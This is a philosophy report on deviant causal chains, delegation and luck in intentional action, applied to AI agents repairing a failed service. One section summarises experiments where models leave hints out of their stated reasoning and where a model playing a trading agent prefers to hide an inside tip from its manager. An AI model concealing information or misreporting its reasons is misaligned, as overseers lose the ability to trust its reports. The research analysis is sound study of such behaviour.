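Buckareff applies heteromesial deviance to a debate about free will. Derk Pereboom described four versions of a story in which Professor Plum murders Ms White. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason more selfishly, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. In the second, neuroscientists programmed Plum when they created him, and in the third, a strict upbringing shaped him. In the last, Plum is an ordinary man who kills her for selfish reasons in a deterministic world, where earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first version and that the last doesn't differ from it in any relevant way, so he isn't responsible in the last version either.

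Buckareff thinks the button case differs from the deterministic version. He compares the button case step by step with Peacocke's. Plum intends to decide whether to kill White, and the neuroscientists know this. They intend him to form the intention to kill her, and they alter his brain to make sure that he does. Buckareff concludes that the chain is heteromesially deviant and that Plum doesn't decide anything. In the deterministic version, nobody else guides Plum's deliberation, so the decision is his own. Determinism itself makes no difference on this account, because the decision would still not have been Plum's if the neuroscientists had only made it more likely.

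The comparison with Peacocke's case has some weaknesses. Peacocke's patient has already chosen her movement, and someone else carries out her choice. Plum intends only to make up his mind, and the neuroscientists determine the result. Buckareff answers that the agent's intention and the neuroscientist's need not match. In his example, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, while a neuroscientist who interferes with her brain intends only that she donate to some famine relief organisation. But Maria has chosen to donate, whereas Plum hasn't chosen to kill.

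Another difference is that Peacocke's patient does nothing more after forming her intention, whereas Plum goes on to reason. In Pereboom's version, the neuroscientists press the button just before Plum starts deliberating. He then weighs his reasons, but the selfish ones count for more than they otherwise would. Buckareff describes the neuroscientists as intervening during the deliberation and guiding it, which brings the story closer to Peacocke's.

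Pereboom remarks that learning that the home team lost can make people more selfish without ending their agency. Buckareff agrees, but points out that nobody in that case is trying to produce a particular decision. Suppose, though, that an enemy of White tells Plum the score because she knows it will make him selfish enough to kill. Plum still decides, even though another agent intends the result. The button, by contrast, bypasses his ability to respond to what he learns, and that seems to matter more than whether someone intends the outcome.

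Pereboom also claims that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that came into existence by chance manipulated him in the same way. Buckareff accepts that a device can cause heteromesial deviance, on the grounds that it carries out its designer's intentions. These grounds don't cover a machine without a designer, although it would change Plum's brain in the same way. Buckareff could reply that any outside guidance removes agency, but then the involvement of a second agent would no longer explain the loss of agency.

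These objections concern the button case and don't affect Buckareff's claim that ordinary deterministic causes leave agency intact. An intention can make a movement inevitable and still produce it through the agent's own control.

### When another person's act is part of the plan

In Bernstein's case Bad Shot, Assassin A misses, and the noise of his shot wakes Assassin B, who then kills the target. Bernstein specifies that B would not have fired if A had not woken him, so the death depends on A's shot. Unlike Peacocke's patient, A performs an action, since he aims and fires intentionally. B also has his own reasons for shooting and isn't trying to carry out A's intention. If A had shot at someone else, the noise would still have woken B, who would still have killed his own target.

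Most causal chains that run through other people aren't deviant. Stout says he can get a banana eaten without eating it himself, by getting his four-year-old daughter to eat it. He brings about the result intentionally, but she does the eating. Blomberg draws a similar distinction for killing. If the word "kill" rules out an intermediary who acts intentionally, someone who gets another person to kill hasn't killed anyone, but he can still be responsible for the killing.

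Delegation differs from deviance because the first agent's plan includes the other person's act, and that act happens for the reason the plan depends on. The first agent may have asked for the act, agreed on a shared plan, or relied on a choice he expects the other person to make. Varying what the first agent knows and does about the other person shows the difference.

| How the other assassin comes to shoot | What A was counting on | Does A bring about the death intentionally? |
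|---|---|---|
| A asks B to kill the victim, and B does | B's agreement to the request | Yes |
| A and B agree that B will fire if A misses, and A misses | Their shared plan | Yes |
| A knows that B will shoot the victim if he wakes, and fires into the air to wake him | B's own choice | Yes |
| A doesn't know that B is there, and his missed shot wakes him | Only his own aim | No |
| A asks B, who refuses, but C overhears and kills the victim for reasons of his own | B's agreement to the request | No |

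The last row shows that it isn't enough for the plan to include *someone* else's act. C's shot has the same result as the shot A asked for, but it doesn't come about through B's agreement.

Reliance also requires more than foresight. Suppose A knows that B is asleep next door and might wake up, but fires intending only to hit the victim with his own shot. If he misses and B then kills the victim, the chain is still deviant, because A wasn't using B to reach his goal. Experimenters have studied how people judge an agent when another person completes the chain, and courts ask a related question when a third party's act comes between a defendant's conduct and the harm.

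### The engineer who answers an alert

In the failed-service case, suppose the agent tries to restore the old configuration file but doesn't have permission to change it. The failed call raises an alert. An engineer on duty reads the alert, inspects the service, restores the file and restarts the service. When the agent next checks, the service is responding.

The engineer restored the service intentionally, but the agent did not. As in Bad Shot, the agent acted on purpose and failed, and the disturbance led someone else to achieve the intended result. In the case of the crashed monitor, where a safety routine repaired everything, nobody restored the service intentionally.

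The best argument for the opposite verdict is that, unlike rival assassins, the agent and the engineer work for the same operator towards the same goal. The operator set up the alert so that failed repairs would reach an engineer, so the engineer's repair isn't a coincidence, and one could see the agent's call as the first step in an arrangement that worked as intended.

However, that arrangement was the operator's plan. The agent planned to restore the file itself, without depending on an engineer. If its plan had included the alert as a fallback, or if it had responded to the failure by asking the engineer for help, it would have got the service running intentionally, through someone else. Merely knowing that failed calls raise alerts would not be enough, because the agent could foresee the alert without relying on it.

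### The checker that rewrites a command

Suppose the operator has installed a second model that checks every call before the computer runs it. The agent plans to restore the failed service's configuration, but a sampling error puts another service's file into the call. The checker replaces the call with the correct command without telling the agent. The agent then restarts the service, which loads the restored settings and works.

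We don't need to settle whether the checking model has intentions of its own, because Buckareff argues that a device that is not an agent can still make a chain heteromesially deviant if it carries out its designer's intentions. By contrast, he thinks a reliable implant that replaces damaged parts of someone's brain leaves their agency intact, because it works as part of them. He says the same about helpers who have pledged to serve the first agent's goals, although he adds that they would share responsibility for the result.

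The checker could resemble either the implant or the designer's device, depending on how it chooses the replacement. If it examined the service, worked out a remedy and substituted it for the agent's call, it would have chosen the same command even if the agent had planned something else, so the agent didn't restore the service intentionally. But if the checker compared the call with the agent's written plan and corrected the mismatch, it acted more like a copy-editor fixing a typing error. The agent decided what to restore and when to issue the call, so it restored the service intentionally, with help.

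To tell the two kinds of checker apart, a tester could have the agent plan a harmless change to a healthy service and make the same slip. A checker that follows the plan would make the harmless change, whereas one that follows its own judgement might repair the failed service.

Someone could argue that the agent succeeded intentionally even when the checker chose the remedy, because the correction was not accidental. Yashin describes a brain–computer interface that fails to recognise a user's command, until an unrelated computing error cancels the mistake. He counts this chain as deviant. In another of his cases, someone adds a module meant to scramble some of the commands sent through a perfect interface, but the module fails, the right command goes through, and the user acts normally. Yashin explains the difference by whether the fault lies inside or outside the system through which the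 user acts. Unlike the computing error, the checker is there to correct calls. If it belongs to the agent's system, that system reliably turns bad calls into good ones.

But this argument shows at most that the agent and the checker together restored the service. It doesn't show that the agent's plan controlled the repair, because this checker would have ignored the plan.

A checker that doesn't intervene doesn't affect whether the agent acts intentionally. Stout changes the story of Ann so that she steps in only if Tom isn't going to look at his watch. If he looks without her help, he does it himself, even though she would have made him look if he hadn't. Likewise, an agent that issues the right call restores the service intentionally, even if the checker would have replaced a wrong one.

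### The sub-agent that takes another route

Finally, suppose a lead agent starts a sub-agent, another AI agent that follows its instructions, and tells it to get the service running again. The lead expects the sub-agent to undo the configuration change, but the sub-agent instead starts a new copy of the service from a backup and redirects visitors to it.

The lead got the service running intentionally. It asked for the result and left the method to the sub-agent, so it was relying in part on the sub-agent's choice. Similarly, a passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the station gets there intentionally, even if the driver takes an unexpected road.

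A critic could object that the lead never issued a call that changed the service. This objection is about who did the repair, and it is a good reason to say that the sub-agent restored the service and the lead had it restored, just as Stout's daughter eats the banana and he gets it eaten. A critic could also object that the lead's plan, if it wrote one, was to have the change undone. Whether this matters depends on what the lead told the sub-agent, because an instruction limits the sub-agent's choice and an unstated expectation doesn't. If the lead had told the sub-agent to undo the change and do nothing else, the service would be running only because the sub-agent disobeyed, and the lead's success would be deviant. The same would be true if the lead had asked it only to read the log.

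Deviance in a sub-agent's action also passes to the lead agent that delegated the task. If the sub-agent uses the wrong path and crashes the monitor, which triggers the safety routine, the service comes back, but the sub-agent didn't repair it intentionally. Because the lead was relying on the sub-agent to make the repair, the lead didn't get the service running intentionally either.

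## Deviance between reasons and intention

In most of the cases so far, the deviance occurred after the agent had formed a plan. Antecedential deviance occurs earlier, while the agent is forming an intention. The agent's reasons favour the intention and cause it, but the agent never takes them as reasons for it. Everything after that can go as planned.

### Deciding to send an email

Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* compares two people who have each drafted a scathing email after an irritating exchange. Aidan sends his because it will feel good to tell the others off. Diana doesn't intend to send hers, but the thought of how good it would feel makes her finger tremble with excitement, and the tremble clicks the mouse. The same reason caused both emails to be sent, but only Aidan sent his for that reason.

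Diana, like Davidson's original climber, never decides to do anything. In many published examples, as in these two, the reason causes the movement directly, so the examples don't isolate the link between reasons and intention. A small change to Diana's story isolates it. Suppose the thought of how good it would feel agitates her so much that she just wants the draft off her screen. She could send it or delete it, and she decides to send it because the cursor is already over the send button. She then clicks, on purpose and with a steady hand.

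The prospect of feeling good was a reason to send the email, and it caused her decision to send it. But she didn't decide to send it for that reason. If deleting the draft had been the satisfying choice, the thought of that would have agitated her just as much, and she would still have picked the button under the cursor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons. Normative reasons favour or justify an action, as a well-informed, impartial observer would judge it. Motivating reasons are those that the agent takes to favour the action and that guide her. The prospect of feeling good moved Diana, but it was not a motivating reason in this sense.

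Mele's Fred copied the wrongly circled letter onto his answer sheet. He also went wrong before he formed his final intention, but he did take that letter as a reason to fill in the space.

### Rationalisation and bad reasoning

In everyday use, unlike Davidson's, people rationalise when they give a reason that wasn't their real one, and the word has that meaning here.

Blake-Turner imagines bringing an umbrella on a rainy day because it goes with his outfit. If he told a practical friend that he had brought it because of the rain, he would be rationalising. The rain is a good reason to bring an umbrella, but it did not cause him to bring one. Diana's reason did cause her decision. If she later said that she sent the email for the satisfaction of it, she would be wrong about why she sent it, but she would be citing one of the causes. Checking whether the cited reason made a difference would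 therefore show that his explanation is wrong, but not that hers is.

In bad reasoning, the agent takes something as a reason but gets its weight or relevance wrong. Blake-Turner's example is a bomb disposer, Geri, who believes that cutting a blue wire will defuse any bomb. For the type of bomb in front of her, the wire's being blue happens to be an excellent reason to cut it. She cuts it because it is blue, and this defuses the bomb. Geri would also have cut a blue wire that set the bomb off, so Blake-Turner concludes that acting for a good reason takes more than acting for a reason that happens to be good. Still, Geri did cut the wire because it was blue, whereas we can't say that Diana sent her email for the satisfaction of sending it.

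### Whether the act is still intentional

Most people would probably say that Diana sent the email intentionally in the altered story, because she knew what the button did, decided to press it and pressed it. But she didn't send the email for the satisfaction of it.

Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, gives an account of acting for a reason that shows where her case fails. Put simply, a person does something for a reason if:

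1. She takes the consideration as a reason for the action, or is disposed to give it as one.
2. She intends to perform the action.
3. She performs it.
4. Her taking the consideration as a reason, or her disposition to give it as one, causes the intention in a non-deviant way.
5. The intention causes and guides the action in a non-deviant way.

The altered Diana can meet every condition except the fourth. If someone asked her what counted in favor of sending the email, she might well mention how good it would feel, but her disposition to give that answer didn't produce her intention. In Blake-Turner's original story, she fails the second condition because she never intends to send anything.

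Schlosser considers it plausible and well established that an action is intentional if an intention causes and guides it. On that view, the origin of the intention doesn't matter. But as Blake-Turner notes, many philosophers follow Davidson in defining an intentional action as one done for a reason. In *Acting for Reasons*, Robert Audi says only that an action done for a reason apparently must be intentional, and treats it as a further question which of these notions are equivalent.

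The two views agree about the altered Diana because she had a reason for pressing the button, which was to get rid of the draft. They disagree if we remove that reason. Suppose the agitation leaves her set on sending the email, with no thought of clearing the screen and no other reason to send it. On Davidson's definition she doesn't send it intentionally, but on the other view she does. The second answer seems better, since she knows what she is doing and could stop if she changed her mind. Cases where somebody else implants the intention are harder, as the dispute over Professor Plum showed.

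Antecedential deviance differs from the other kinds in that the resulting act can be fully intentional, as Diana's can. The climber didn't let go intentionally, and the gunman didn't kill intentionally. Her case therefore doesn't strictly fit the definition of a deviant causal chain at the start of this report, but it belongs with the others because it has the same structure one step earlier, in which a cause with the right content leads to the right effect in the wrong way. The deviance means only that she didn't act for that reason, though that can matter a good deal. Audi points out that if Kant was right, we can't know the moral worth of an action without knowing the reasons for it.

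### What taking something as a reason adds

If a reason can cause a decision without the agent taking it as a reason, we need to know what taking it as a reason involves besides causation.

According to Schlosser, Thomas Scanlon holds that we take something as a reason when we judge, after some reflection, that it really is one. Schlosser thinks this is too demanding because "we usually reason with reasons, not about them." Children act for reasons they have never reflected on, and someone who jumps into a river to save a drowning child has no time to reflect.

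Readiness to agree that something is a reason is too weak a requirement on its own. Schlosser imagines George, who grew up among racists and is still disposed to assent to racist claims, but rejects them whenever he thinks about them and never acts on them. Diana's case raises another difficulty, since a person can hold a judgement that plays no part in her decision. She could sincerely believe that the satisfaction was a good reason to send the email and still decide out of agitation.

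Another answer, described by Blake-Turner, is that the reason has to cause the action in such a way that the action *manifests* a disposition to treat it as a reason. Someone with that disposition will cite the reason if asked, and will normally hold back if she learns that it is false or doesn't support the action. If they learned at the last moment that nobody would ever read the email, Aidan would stop but Diana would still click.

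The word "manifests" matters because a disposition can be present without being at work. Blake-Turner borrows an example from Ernest Sosa in which a fragile vase falls and shatters, but only because a demon who hates to see fragile things hit hard surfaces zaps it on impact. The vase breaks because it is fragile, but its breaking doesn't manifest its fragility.

Critics object that distinguishing between manifesting a disposition and merely behaving in line with it restates the original problem. Blake-Turner replies that even so, the problem now belongs to a much wider class, since vases, like people, have dispositions. He adds that if the manifested disposition already picks out which reason a person acted on, it isn't clear why causal theorists need the reason to be a cause as well.

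Schlosser combines elements of these answers. On his account, a person takes something as a reason in her practical reasoning if she takes it to be the case, this disposes her to act, she is aware that it does, and she is disposed to offer it when people discuss what justifies the action. The disposition to offer it must also be a non-deviant cause of the disposition to act. She doesn't have to think explicitly about reasons, so the account covers children and people acting in emergencies. But the definition itself uses the term "non-deviant". Schlosser refers to his other work, where he argues that a chain is non-deviant if every segment manifests a disposition of a kind that rationalises the next step. This view brings back the objection about manifestation.

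None of these answers defines taking something as a reason without assuming something close to it, but the dispositional answer suggests a practical test. We can change what the reason favours while keeping its other effects, such as Diana's agitation, and see whether the decision changes accordingly.

### A crowded context

In the failed-service case, suppose the agent's context begins with an instruction to diagnose a fault before planning a repair, followed by an example plan for each common kind of fault. The faulty configuration makes the service write the same error to its log thousands of times. When the agent opens the log, the harness makes room by deleting older text, including the instruction and all but one of the examples. The remaining example contains the words "roll back". The model copies it and writes a plan to undo the last configuration change and then restart the service.

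The log shows that the configuration change caused the failure, so it favours this plan. The log also caused the agent to adopt the plan, but through its length rather than its content, because it pushed out everything that would have competed with the example. The calls then went through as intended, and the service recovered in the way the agent had planned.

The reason can still count as a cause, even though it lies in the log's content and only the log's length had any effect. The fault that makes a rollback the right remedy also made the log so long. And on Davidson's view, whether one event causes another doesn't depend on how we describe them. The log's arrival in the context was one event, which we can describe as the arrival of the evidence or of a lot of text. The same goes for Diana, whose thought caused her decision by being upsetting.

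Comparing the plan with the calls and their effects would reveal nothing here, since they all match. A tester has to go back to the moment before the agent wrote the plan and change what was in the context. The table compares the crowded context with three other ways in which the agent might have reached the same plan:

- **Ordinary reasoning:** the agent reads the log, sees that the change caused the failure and plans to undo it.
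- **Rationalisation:** the context contained only the "roll back" example from the start. The agent copies it and then reports that the log was its reason.
- **Bad reasoning:** the agent assumes that the latest change is always to blame. It sees in the log that someone changed the configuration and looks no further.

| How the agent reached its plan | An equally long log lists the change but blames a full disk | There is no log | The leftover example is "free up disk space" |
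|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | Plan changes | Plan changes | Plan stays |
| Crowded context | Plan stays | Plan changes | Plan changes |
| Rationalisation | Plan stays | Plan stays | Plan changes |
| Bad reasoning | Plan stays | Plan changes | Plan stays |

Each row has a different pattern, so a tester can tell the cases apart by comparing the results of all three changes. The tester would have to repeat each run many times, because sampling can also change a plan.

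### Experiments on what moves a model's decision

Researchers have run experiments of this general kind, although none of them set out to find antecedential deviance.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. The six kinds of hint included a user's stated opinion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

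When the model leaves the hint out of its reasoning and gives other grounds, those grounds look like rationalisation, since it chose a different answer without the hint. But the experiment doesn't show deviance, because a user's opinion is some evidence about the right answer, and a model may take it as a reason without writing that down. On Schlosser's and Blake-Turner's accounts, it would matter whether the model cited the hint when asked what justified its answer. Its unprompted reasoning is only indirect evidence of whether it would.

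Shkolnikov tested explanations more directly, using the open models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He told them to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was then in the same state, so none could contain its own choice, and when the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options. When he instead sampled an option and put it into the conversation, the models' later preference matched it in about 99% of cases, and their explanations fitted whichever option had come up. In a control where the conversation included both a choice and a reason for it from the start, the models gave that reason when explaining the choice.

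The explanations of sampled choices are a clear case of rationalisation, because the models produced them only after the choice was in the conversation. The control shows that the models could also report a reason supplied beforehand, but not that this reason led them to choose anything, because the experimenter had made the choice.

Shkolnikov compares his standard of evidence to Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely rationalises an action and the reason for which someone performs it. On his view, an objective belongs to a system only if there is causal evidence that it organises what the system does. One of his experiments comes close to antecedential deviance. The models played Alpha, an automated trader that had acted on an inside tip, and a manager asked whether Alpha had received non-public information. In some runs the prompt gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly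 returns. Shkolnikov also varied whether concealing the tip would preserve the trade's gains or forfeit them.

With positively worded questions, the objective raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment preserved the gains, as we would expect if the model took the objective as a reason. But it also raised the preference by 3 points when concealment forfeited the gains, even though an objective of making money is a reason against a lie that loses money. For Qwen, the figures were 9 and 4 points. So part of the objective's influence apparently didn't depend on which answer it favoured. When concealment preserved the gains, that part pushed towards the favoured answer, but not because the objective favoured it.

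This evidence is weak. Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory, and his checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard. A model that believed concealment was always to its advantage would be reasoning soundly from a false belief, which isn't deviance. He also measured only a preference between two answers, not a plan.

Another of his results looks more like ordinary responsiveness to reasons. The models preferred concealment more strongly when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even with no money at stake. Concealing something from a person who already knows it is pointless, so the information about the manager influenced the models in the direction its content would suggest. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the questions. For Gemma, it was 59 points when they were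 worded positively and 8 when they were worded negatively.

Sampling can also separate a decision from the reasons. Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. Where the sampling method could still return the false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. This is neither deviance nor rationalisation, because the log didn't cause the false answer by a strange route and the model gave no reason for it.

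Jia's experiments bear most directly on the leftover example. Besides swapping the deciding information, Jia added an irrelevant suggestion to some prompts that still contained the right information. With the safeguard program in place, both models chose correctly every time despite the suggestion. But they were right only 3.3% of the time when the prompt contained just the surface description of an event, and at most 20.8% of the time when it contained just information about which actions were usually correct. Most of these choices were wrong, so they aren't cases of deviance. The results suggest that a stray "roll back" does little harm while an agent is still using the evidence in its log, and that the danger comes when the evidence no longer controls the choice. Jia's prompts were short, so they don't show how easily a very long log would make an agent stop using the evidence.

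## Lucky success and how it differs from deviance

A success can be an accident even when every link in the causal chain works normally. Suppose someone guesses a stranger's phone number and gets it right. He intended to name the number, his intention caused him to say it, and he succeeded in the way he planned, but he had almost no chance of being right.

Philosophers often use "luck" for both improbable success and deviance. Here, a success is lucky if it was improbable when the agent tried, while deviance depends only on the causal route to the success. A success can therefore be lucky, deviant, both or neither.

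| | Planned route | Deviant route |
|---|---|---|
| **Success was likely** | An expert marksman aims at a target and hits it | An expert throws a knife at a man with a very weak heart, who dies of fright before it arrives |
| **Success was unlikely** | A novice's barrel wavers as he fires, but the bullet flies straight to the target | A poor shot misses his victim, and the noise stampedes the pigs that trample him |

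Davidson doesn't say how good a shot his gunman is. If the gunman rarely misses, the victim's death was likely when he fired, even though being trampled by pigs was unlikely. The stampede case belongs in the bottom row only if the gunman is a poor shot.

In the original story that psychologists use, the novice's hand slips on the barrel, so part of the movement isn't what he intended, which adds some basic deviance to the luck. The novice in the table fires when and how he means to, but his aim is bad. Cova reports in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* that, in a survey using the original story, 79% of people said the expert hit the bullseye intentionally and 28% said the novice did.

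A success can be lucky without being deviant, and this is fairly uncontroversial. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) imagines someone whose attempts succeed 4% of the time, with no relevant difference between the causal pathways of the successes and the failures. He counts the successes as lucky but not deviant.

The case of the frightened victim is more controversial. On Shepherd's account, a plan causes behaviour non-deviantly if, in circumstances like the actual ones, the same causal pathway leads to that degree of success often enough. The victim's weak heart is one of the circumstances, so a thrown knife would frighten him to death almost every time. If the thrower planned only to kill him by throwing a knife, the account seems to count this chain as non-deviant. Shepherd accepts similar results elsewhere. He sees nothing deviant about a basketball player's shots that keep bouncing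 strangely on the rim and going in.

A case from Katherine Hawley suggests that a reliable route can still be deviant. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, describe Susie, who believes that she can annoy Joe by smoking. Joe is actually annoyed by the way she taps her cigarette box, which she does whenever she smokes. She succeeds every time, but she doesn't annoy him intentionally, because she doesn't know what annoys him. Shepherd also requires a good plan for intentional action, so he could say that Susie's plan is bad. But he thinks false expectations matter because they make success less likely, and Susie's don't.

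Some people will still say that the knife-thrower killed intentionally, perhaps because the knife would have killed the man a moment later. Susie's case is clearer because her smoking would never have annoyed Joe by itself.

### How much luck is too much

Mele and Paul Moser proposed an analysis of intentional action in 1994 that limits the role of luck. Shepherd quotes it in full. In simpler words, someone does something intentionally if and only if:

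1. She does it, and doing it is an action.
2. She follows a plan that is part of her intention.
3. Either events don't differ much from what her evidence made likely, or her success shows a reliable skill at doing the thing in that way.
4. Her route is a reliable way to succeed, and its reliability depends on her having reliable control over whether she succeeds.

The first half of the third condition deals with cases like Ann's. Ann works at a concert hall, where she hands men blue slips from her left pocket. One slip is really white litmus paper, which turns blue when a man called Harry touches it. Harry gets a blue slip, as Ann intended, but not in the way her evidence suggested he would. According to *Skill, luck, control, and intentional action* (2007), the third condition excludes unskilled successes, while the fourth excludes skilled successes that still result from luck or chance,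 including deviant ones.

The fourth condition amounts to saying that an intentional success must not depend too heavily on luck. It is difficult to say how heavily is too heavily, because "reliable" could mean many things. The obvious answer would be a minimum probability of success, but three examples show why this doesn't work:

- **Mike's dice.** Mike wins $20 if he throws anything except a double six. The probability is 35/36, or about 97% (Shepherd puts it close to 92%). Mele and Moser deny that he throws a winning roll intentionally, because he has no control over which sides land face up.
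- **Alvin's lottery.** Pavese and colleagues describe an employee who has to enter his company's lottery but hates the prize, a cruise. He picks one number out of a million, hoping to lose, and loses. The probability of this was 99.9999%, but it seems wrong to say that he lost intentionally.
- **A lethal device.** Joshua Gert pointed out that someone who triggers a device with a 92% chance of killing a person, and does kill them, clearly does so intentionally. This person can't improve the odds either.

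Alvin and Mike had better odds than the killer, so a minimum probability that let the killer in would let them in too.

Shepherd responds by accepting that Mike succeeds intentionally, and compares him to Nash, a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws. Nash can sometimes improve his chances by concentrating, but even when he has done everything he can, he sometimes misses. Shepherd thinks reliability is the most we can ask of either of them.

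But Nash and Mike differ in another way. If Nash wanted to miss, he would miss. If Mike wanted a double six, he would throw the dice just as he does now and probably still not get one. Similarly, Alvin would have lost even if he had wanted to win, whereas someone who wanted the victim to live would leave the lethal device alone. This seems to explain why we hesitate about Mike and Alvin. Their successes were probable, and so not lucky by the definition used here, but those successes had little to do with what they wanted.

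This doesn't explain what is wrong with the novice's shot. He wouldn't have hit the target if he had wanted to miss it, so his success did depend on what he wanted. The shot was just unlikely to succeed. The fourth condition excludes the novice because his route was unreliable, and it excludes Alvin because his route's reliability didn't come from him.

Neither half of the condition specifies the limit. According to Shepherd, making 40% of three-point shots in games is excellent, and it would be strange to say that a player who does this never makes them intentionally. The limit therefore seems to vary with the difficulty of the task, and perhaps also with how we describe what the person did.

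### Kraemer's puzzle

Joan wants to kill Bill. She can pull a lever that opens one of ten boxes in his room at random. Box eight contains poison and the others are empty. She pulls the lever, box eight opens and Bill dies. Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* uses this case to present a puzzle that Ronald Butler raised in 1978 and Eric Kraemer sharpened the same year. Joan seems to have killed Bill intentionally, but she doesn't seem to have opened box eight intentionally.

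This is puzzling because Bill dies if and only if box eight opens. Once Joan pulls the lever, each event has a probability of 1 in 10. If opening the box was too lucky to be intentional, killing Bill should have been as well.

Kraemer thought that Joan had more control over the killing than over opening box eight, because she could have opted out of the killing. But she could also have opted out of opening box eight by leaving the lever alone, and once she pulled it she couldn't opt out of either. Pavese and Henne, in *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer's Puzzle*, credit this objection to E. J. Lowe.

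Cova and other researchers suggested in 2012 that "intentionally" can mean either that the agent wanted to do the thing or that she had control over it. Joan killed Bill intentionally in the first sense, but she didn't open box eight intentionally in the second. But if Joan knows where the poison is, she wants box eight to open too, so the suggestion needs an explanation of why we would use one sense for the killing and the other for the box.

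Pavese and Henne's own explanation is that Joan knows how to kill Bill but doesn't know how to open box eight. People's judgements partly support this. In a similar story, the difference between end and means disappeared when the agent knew that the button was rigged to give the right result, and remained when she didn't know. A later test that varied her knowledge directly didn't find the predicted effect on judgements of intention, though a version involving a killing did.

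It is less clear that Joan knows how to kill Bill. Pavese and Henne say that a man who wins a game by rolling a six knows a reliable way to win: play and roll a six. But a method is only as reliable as its steps, and he has no reliable way to roll a six. Joan knows *what would* kill Bill, but she knows just as well what would open box eight.

The remaining explanations depend on comparisons. One is that Joan's action made Bill's death more likely but didn't favour box eight over the other boxes. Pulling the lever raised the probability of his death from about 0 to 1 in 10, and did the same for the probability of box eight opening, but it made all ten boxes equally likely to open. Quillien attributes to Blumberg and Hawthorne the idea that people compare Bill's death with his survival, but box eight with the other boxes.

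Quillien proposes that we call an outcome intentional when the agent's desire for it was a strong cause of it. If Joan hadn't wanted to kill Bill, she wouldn't have pulled the lever, and he would have lived. If she had wanted box three to open instead of box eight, she would still have pulled the same lever, and box eight might still have opened. So her desire was a strong cause of Bill's death but not of box eight opening. Quillien's experiments support this only partly, because people's judgements about causes showed this difference in a story about a killing but not in one about a game show.

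Quillien's argument also depends on which desire we imagine in place of the real one. If Joan had wanted box eight to stay shut, she wouldn't have pulled the lever. The asymmetry appears only if we replace her desire for box eight with a desire for another box. Blumberg and Hawthorne's explanation requires the same choice, and neither explanation fully justifies it. It may be natural to compare achieving an end with not achieving it, and a means with other possible means.

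If that is right, we can't tell from Joan's odds whether she acted intentionally until we say what we are comparing the outcome with. Someone who applies Mele and Moser's fourth condition strictly would say that Joan didn't kill Bill intentionally either, since her method works only 10% of the time, and would then have to explain why it seems that she did. The badness of killing might be part of the explanation, but not all of it, because the puzzle also arises for the man who wins a game by rolling a six.

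### Sampling and lucky slips

Sampling resembles Joan's lever because a random draw can decide what an AI agent does next. Testers can estimate how likely each action is by running the agent many times from the same context.

Suppose the agent in the failed-service case is about to restart the service and could use any of three commands. The model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and sampling picks the third. The agent still restarts the service intentionally, because all three commands carry out its plan and chance affected only which one it used. This is like taking one of several identical cans from a shelf.

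It is different if the model gives a 97% probability to editing the wrong file and 2% to editing the right one, and sampling happens to pick the right one. The success is lucky, but whether it is also deviant depends on when the draw takes place:

- **While the agent is still choosing.** If its reasoning hasn't settled on a file, the draw makes the choice. The plan then names the right file, and everything follows the plan. This is a lucky success like the novice's.
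- **While it is writing down a choice it has already made.** If its reasoning has settled on the wrong file, the draw puts a different one into the plan. This is like Mele's Fred, who circled the right answer by a slip of the pencil, so the success is deviant as well as lucky.
- **While it is issuing the call.** If the plan already names the wrong file, the call departs from the plan. This is basic deviance, and the success is lucky too.

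The final state of the service is the same in all three cases. In Shkolnikov's equipment-log experiment, sampling sometimes replaced a true answer with a false one, and it could also replace a false answer with a true one.

### A hundred attempts

An agent that is unlikely to succeed once may be likely to succeed eventually. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.98, so the chance that all 100 fail is

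$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.133$$

and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. With 10 attempts it would be about 18%, and it takes 228 attempts to reach 99%.

This depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the agent starts each one from the same mistaken diagnosis, they tend to fail together. In the extreme case, one hidden fact determines whether they all succeed or all fail, so 100 attempts have the same 2% chance of producing a success as one attempt. Attempts on a live service aren't independent either, because each can change the service before the next one.

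Whether the system solves the task intentionally depends on whether it can recognise the right attempt. If it can't, and it has to hand in a single answer, the chance that the answer is right is still 2%, whichever attempt it picks. If it hands in all 100 and an evaluator gives it credit because one is right, it is the evaluator who recognised the right answer. We wouldn't say that a student had solved a problem by giving an examiner a hundred different answers.

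If the system can recognise the right attempt, it can plan to keep trying until one passes its check. This plan works 87% of the time, and its reliability comes partly from the system's own check, as Mele and Moser's fourth condition requires. If the system had a different goal, it would keep a different attempt. It therefore seems reasonable to say it solves the task intentionally, even though the successful attempt was lucky. Similarly, a person who tries every key on a ring opens the door intentionally, even though it was luck that the seventh key was the right one. Both cases are much like Joan's, except that her plan is less reliable.

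A lucky guess doesn't become skilful just because the system makes many guesses. But the plan only requires that some guess succeed, and the system would have done just as well if a different one had.

Real checks make mistakes, and even rare mistakes matter when most attempts are wrong. Suppose the check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of producing an accepted right answer and about a 1% chance (0.98 × 1%) of producing an accepted wrong one. If the system stops at the first accepted answer, that answer is right only about two times in three. With a limit of 100 attempts, the system returns a right answer about 64% of the time, a wrong one about 31% of the time, and nothing about 5% of the time.

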